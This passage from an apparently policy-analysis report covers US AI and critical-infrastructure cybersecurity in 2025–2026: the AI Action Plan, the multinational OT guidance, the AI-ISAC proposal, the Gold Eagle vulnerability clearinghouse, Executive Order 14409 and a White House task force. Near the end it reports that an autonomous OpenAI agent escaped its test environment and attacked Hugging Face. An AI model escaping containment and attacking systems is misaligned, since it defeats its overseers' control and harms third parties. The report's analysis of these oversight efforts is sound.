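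CyberScoop noted that the plan proposes no new spending and does not explain how poorer utilities would pay for AI defenses, which in mid-2025 still needed skilled people to run them. The best reply is that automation helps most where staff are scarce, so a small utility with one computer technician may gain more from it than a bank with a large security team. But the utility must be able to get the tools. More than a year after the plan's release, over 100 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa, signed an open letter urging governments, AI labs and security vendors to give infrastructure operators wider access to defensive AI, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). Some of the signers sell such tools, but the letter still suggests that the plan's encouragement had not been enough.

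Cybersecurity Dive doubted that the agencies could carry out the plan after the administration's staff cuts, because NIST was losing AI and cybersecurity researchers and layoffs at CISA could make new projects harder to manage. Using existing channels to share vulnerabilities would save some work. The administration also recommended that NIST, CAISI and other agencies prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, but this meant rebuilding expertise while agencies were still losing it.

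The Institute for Security and Technology, or IST (2025), welcomed much of the plan but thought it paid too little attention to the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. It also saw a conflict between protecting American AI and promoting open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Chinese military organizations. R Street regarded support for open models as a national security advantage. The administration argued for open models on the grounds that many organizations have sensitive data they cannot send to an outside AI company. That argument applies well to infrastructure, where such data includes a utility's network diagrams.

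IST noted that companies building AI data centers and power supplies on federal land would have to meet baseline security requirements, and it called for similar measures across the energy sector. It was particularly concerned about the small, scattered power sources that increasingly supply the grid. The usual objection to such requirements is their cost to small operators.

Civil society groups objected to the plan's overall direction before the White House published it on July 23. More than 90 of them backed a "People's AI Action Plan", which New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) announced on July 22. They thought technology companies had shaped the White House plan for their own benefit. In the coalition's announcement from the AI Now Institute, Cathy Kennedy, president of the union National Nurses United, said nurses did not want patients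 "being used as guinea pigs" for untested AI. She supported AI that improves care and opposed using it to cut labor costs.

Kennedy's objection is serious for a "try-first" policy in hospitals, because patients bear the risk of experiments that managers choose. A well-run sandbox could partly address it by limiting who is exposed and publishing the results, but that would depend on conditions the administration left to regulators.

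Some coalition members approved of parts of the plan once they had read it. Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* accused the administration of giving technology companies free rein but credited its work on evaluating AI and its support for research on control and security. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that the increased attention to the security of AI systems was positive, but called the plan "highly unbalanced" towards promoting the technology.

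Infrastructure companies mostly praised parts of the plan other than its security proposals. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, welcomed faster permits, data centers and more American energy. The telecommunications company Lumen wanted quicker approval for fiber networks. Jay Timmons of the National Association of Manufacturers said factories had used AI for years to make shop floors safer. But the White House chose these statements, and they reveal little about what operators thought of the security proposals.

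### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published the detailed advice on AI in OT that the Action Plan lacks. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate led the work, with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance has four principles:

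1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to work with it.
2. Consider whether there is a good case for using AI in OT at all.
3. Set up governance, and test AI systems thoroughly.
4. Build in oversight and fail-safes.

Under the second principle, an operator should check whether an established technology would work before choosing AI. The agencies give the example of a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. The danger is fairly mild, since a wrong prediction may lead the company to replace equipment too early.

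The agencies distinguish predictive models, which typically work close to the machinery and might detect an unusual vibration, from large language models, which usually belong in the business offices. Because language models can invent plausible but false answers, the agencies advise that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. Where possible, the plant should send selected data out to the AI system without giving the system a permanent connection back in, so that an attacker who takes over the AI has no open path to the equipment.

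Human oversight depends on the information people get, so the agencies want operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps, one of which is failing. If it catches 99% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones, it will usually raise about ten false alarms along with the real one. An employee who sees ten false warnings out of eleven may start to ignore them all. Staff can also lose the skill to run equipment by hand if they rely on AI for too long. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own observations.

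As a fail-safe, operators should decide in advance how badly an AI system may perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should know how to bypass or replace the AI, and their emergency plans should cover AI failures and attacks on the AI. They should also ask suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.

All of this is voluntary. BP was the only infrastructure operator named among the contributors, most of which were security and networking companies.

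Specialists generally approved of the guidance. In CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, Diana Kelley of the security company Noma said AI should act as an adviser and not a controller. She imagined a language model at a water plant misreading odd sensor data and recommending the wrong chemical dose, which could happen without an attacker breaking in. *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* (Sivesind, 2025) quotes April Lenhard of Qualys, who called for AI to be used as "an extra set of eyes and not as an unsupervised pair of hands". Marcus Fowler of Darktrace Federal welcomed the emphasis on detecting unusual behavior, though Darktrace sells products that do this and had contributed to the guidance.

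Floris Dankaart of the consulting firm NCC Group expected a shortage of AI skills in operational technology (OT) teams to be a major challenge and recommended starting with small pilot projects (Robb, 2026, *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*). Robb also reported that staff at pipelines and power plants already used ChatGPT widely and would find ways around a ban. Waiting to adopt AI is therefore less safe than it sounds, because employees may use it without the recommended checks.

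The guidance and the Action Plan differ most over whether adopting AI or delaying it needs to be justified. In its summary, NSA (2025) advised operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, whereas the plan treats slow adoption as the problem. The two are reasonably compatible while a company is experimenting. The agencies want operators to test AI away from live equipment first, and the plan's sandboxes and test sites could provide a place to do so. The agencies also found that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing, a gap that NIST's proposed work on energy could help fill.

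The administration's push for defensive AI and the guidance on using it fit together less well at a small utility. The administration is most eager to get these tools to owners with little money, but the guidance calls for test equipment, trained staff, constant monitoring and people ready to take over. The Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, has proposed sharing that burden by expanding voluntary government testing on the model of CyTRICS, an Energy Department program that looks for security flaws in energy equipment. A utility could then rely partly on tests it could not afford to run itself, but it would still need someone on duty who could run the plant without the AI.

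## The AI-ISAC proposal and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, 2025–2026

Many infrastructure companies exchange warnings about attacks through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. The center collects reports from its members, analyzes them and alerts the other members. ISACs usually serve one sector, such as water, finance or health care. The AI-ISAC proposed in the 2025 Action Plan would be the first for a technology. DHS would set it up with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

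### A center for one technology

The difference matters most when several sectors use the same AI. Suppose an attacker learns how to fool a model that a water utility, a gas pipeline and a hospital all use to monitor pumps. The water sector's center would warn water utilities, but the other users might hear later or not at all. A center for AI could warn all of them at once and bring in the model's developer. It would know less about how each plant works, though, so its advice would probably be more general. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would likely help AI companies share information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure operators.

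CISA had already tried to encourage this kind of sharing without a new organization. On January 14, 2025, six days before Biden left office, it released an AI playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and other governments. The playbook explained how partners could voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, what protections applied and what CISA would do with the information.

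The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, saw no need for another center. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Sector centers already discuss AI threats, share information through a national council and know how a threat would affect their members. The government can already send any intelligence it has about AI threats through these channels.

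This argument is strong for attacks that use AI, because a bank has to stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. It is weaker for attacks on AI systems, because the developer may be the only party able to detect tampering with a model and may not belong to the ISACs of the sectors that use it. The IT-ISAC also had an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and government attention.

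Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, shared the worry about duplication. He told an industry conference on February 3, 2026, that the government did not want to copy what companies already had, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He also wanted to get the design right so that AI companies would not feel they needed to create "a separate, parallel group" later. A draft memo with several options was still going through the agencies, and he knew of no timeline.

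As of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, Andersen's remarks appear to be the most recent public statement on the AI-ISAC's status.

In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed another way to organize the government's work with AI companies. It wanted to add AI to the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA leading on its cybersecurity, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The new sector would include model developers, data centers and chipmakers, which could then get federal help with incidents and threat intelligence, often for free. An AI-ISAC would then have its own sector to serve. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, thought the most advanced models would one day count as critical infrastructure, but he predicted that agencies would fight over which should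 lead.

### What sharing depends on

A bank that tells its competitors about a breach could face a lawsuit or trouble with a regulator. The 2015 information-sharing law removes part of that risk. It lets companies share technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it with each other and the government, and it protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing.

The law's original ten-year term ended in 2025. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods and let it lapse in between. The latest renewal, signed on September 2, 2026, expires on December 11, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These short renewals make it hard for companies to build a permanent reporting system that depends on the law's protection.

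Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to renew the law for ten years in the annual defense bill. They argued that AI had shortened the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack, so defenders had to share information faster. Only the House version of the bill contains the ten-year renewal, Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support a long renewal only with new limits on the agency CISA, whose past work on disinformation he regards as a threat to free speech. The Biden administration denied that this work restricted speech. Trump's cyber officials want Congress to renew the law without such conditions.

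Companies lost a separate protection when DHS abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, or CIPAC. The 2015 law covers technical data, such as the internet address an attack came from. CIPAC shielded executives from antitrust and regulatory trouble over what they said in meetings about weaknesses and plans.

By July 2, 2026, CISA had replaced the old council with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which has four types of councils, according to Edwards (2026) in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. Andersen had some good reasons for the redesign. In CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*, he said that the old council had no explicit focus on cybersecurity and that OT specialists had to work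 under the information technology sector's council. But DHS left out the liability protections. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's ISAC, said that industry leaders had relied on them to speak candidly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. If the 2015 law lapses again, companies will lose its protections as well.

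The government also needs staff to read the reports and act on them. CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce between the beginning of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand people had left, including experts in AI security. Trump's budget for the next year proposed cutting CISA by up to $707 million and 766 more full-time posts, even as the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for essential roles.

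The losses affected AI work directly. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it was not among the first agencies to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. An industry source told Axios that it had become harder for companies to know who at CISA should receive threat information. Some experts doubted that CISA had protected infrastructure well even before the cuts. That may be a reason to reform the agency or give its job to another one, but utilities still need an agency they can contact.

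### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that officials were worried attackers could use new AI models to find weaknesses in the software behind banks, hospitals and energy networks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance on getting security tools to organizations that need them, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It says the tools may include the most advanced models "where appropriate".

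This partly answers the complaint that the Action Plan encouraged poorer utilities to use AI defenses without explaining how they would get them. But the order provides no new money. It tells the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could fund applicants developing AI to detect vulnerabilities, which would help toolmakers more directly than the utilities that have to run the tools. CISA's binding directives apply to federal agencies, so a small utility would benefit only from the guidance and services.

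Some help reached smaller organizations by other routes. In September 2026 the nonprofit Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). State, local, tribal and territorial governments and the ISAC that serves them would use AI to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, runs an Energy Department-funded program that assesses the security of its members' offices and OT.

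Under Section 3 of Order 14409, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which AI models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to select those partners, who would get the model early and could use it to strengthen infrastructure security. A hospital's software supplier, for example, might find and fix a flaw before attackers can use the same model to look for it.

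Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. Biden's order had not required a license either, but its reporting rules for developers were meant to be binding. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes Trump's approach as governing AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security and procurement, without a separate regulatory system.

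### How Gold Eagle works

Trump also ordered the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, six weeks after he signed the order. The Treasury manages it, with CISA and the Defense Department, and AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. In an ordinary case the work has five stages:

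1. Coordinate the scanning. If seven organizations scan the same program separately, its maintainers may get seven reports of one flaw. Gold Eagle is supposed to reduce this duplication.
2. Take in reports. Outside researchers and companies submit flaws found with AI through a platform that officials developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The government also plans to search for flaws with models such as Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.
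3. Verify them. An AI tool can report a flaw that does not exist or that nobody could exploit, so someone has to check before a maintainer spends time on it.
4. Rank them. Defenders can't fix everything at once, and a flaw that lets a stranger on the internet control a water pump should come before one that crashes a printer.
5. Get them patched. The software's maker or maintainers write a fix, Gold Eagle helps distribute it, and the owner of each affected system installs it.

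The second stage was already producing a lot of work in July. A White House official told CyberScoop that AI had caused a "step function change" in how many vulnerabilities people were finding. White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but did not say how many it had received or fixed, or how it ranked them. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the announcement also did not name the companies that helped build the system.

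The case for a central clearinghouse is strongest for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool. Many commercial products contained Log4j, but few makers had documented this, so CISA and companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software. AI could find many such flaws quickly, and a volunteer maintainer can handle one verified report more easily than many unchecked ones.

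Patching may be the hardest stage. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association welcomed the use of AI for defense but told S&P Global (2026) that fixes had to arrive as quickly as AI finds the flaws. A power company may also have to wait for a planned shutdown before updating equipment that runs a plant. Until then, discovering a flaw can increase the danger if word of it leaks.

Attackers can exploit some weaknesses without a newly discovered software flaw. Tom Dobbins, who runs the water sector's ISAC, listed OT exposed to the internet, insecure connections through outside contractors and poor basic security at small utilities among the sector's biggest problems (Starks, 2026, *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks*). He also listed vulnerable programmable controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and valves. Gold Eagle could help with flaws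 in the controllers' software, but a utility has to take its own equipment off the public internet.

Companies also have legal questions about reporting. In *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the law firm Steptoe advised them to consider who has authority to report a flaw, whether legal privilege covers the related documents and when to tell the public.

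Gold Eagle and the proposed AI-ISAC would do different jobs:

| | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | DHS | Treasury |
| Deadline for setting it up | None | 30 days |
| Main job | Share warnings about threats to AI systems and related attacks | Use AI to find flaws in software and get them fixed |
| Example | An attacker corrupts the training data of a model that detects failing pumps | An AI model finds a flaw in the software that controls the pumps |
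| Useful response | Warn other users, check the data and perhaps retrain the model | Write a patch and install it |
| Status in early December 2026 | No public sign of a launch | In operation since July |

The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle overlap where AI systems contain ordinary software flaws, which Gold Eagle could handle. Corrupted training data usually has no patch, so users need a warning and advice on what to do until the developer has a sound model. Neither body is designed for the third type of risk in DHS's 2024 guidelines, in which an AI system fails without any attack.

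Gold Eagle also partly follows the IT-ISAC's advice to use existing centers. WaterISAC, the water sector's center, takes part and plans to pass useful findings to its members, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). A small utility can therefore benefit without joining Gold Eagle.

### The task force and the attacks of autumn 2026

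On October 4, 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for the technology. Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said that at the first meeting members set up subcommittees on working with private infrastructure operators, reporting and responding to incidents, and law enforcement.

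The first two subjects are close to CISA's normal work, but the administration left CISA out of its public discussions of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported on November 2 that experts thought this could hurt the group's work with infrastructure operators. CISA leads the government's work with eight of the 16 sectors, so a task force without it would have to rebuild many of those relationships. In October, as CISA was trying to recover, it published a strategy that includes a yearlong review of its services and a sharper focus on threats to infrastructure, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

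The administration has a reasonable case for its arrangement. It launched Gold Eagle in six weeks with existing powers and resources, while a new regulation could have taken years. AI developers have the best models for finding flaws, and they may share more with a government that is not trying to license them. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in late November, presents the work as one coordinated effort. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, had also rejected the idea that Trump was sidelining his agency, telling a conference in June that a search for CISA's name in Order 14409 would find it "all over that executive order". The order does give CISA a part in the tools for operators, the clearinghouse and the testing of models, but it does not give the agency enough people to carry out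 these duties.

The task force met again on November 12 to discuss how to get critical sectors to report attacks that use AI. Over the summer, an autonomous OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed similar cases, often weeks or months after they happened, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. Members talked about national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and about legal protection for infrastructure operators that disclose attacks and vulnerabilities. Such standards could produce reports of AI failures that neither Gold Eagle nor an AI-ISAC is meant to collect. The task force announced no rule or new legal protection.

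On December 5 the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported. The 2015 information-sharing law was due to expire six days later.
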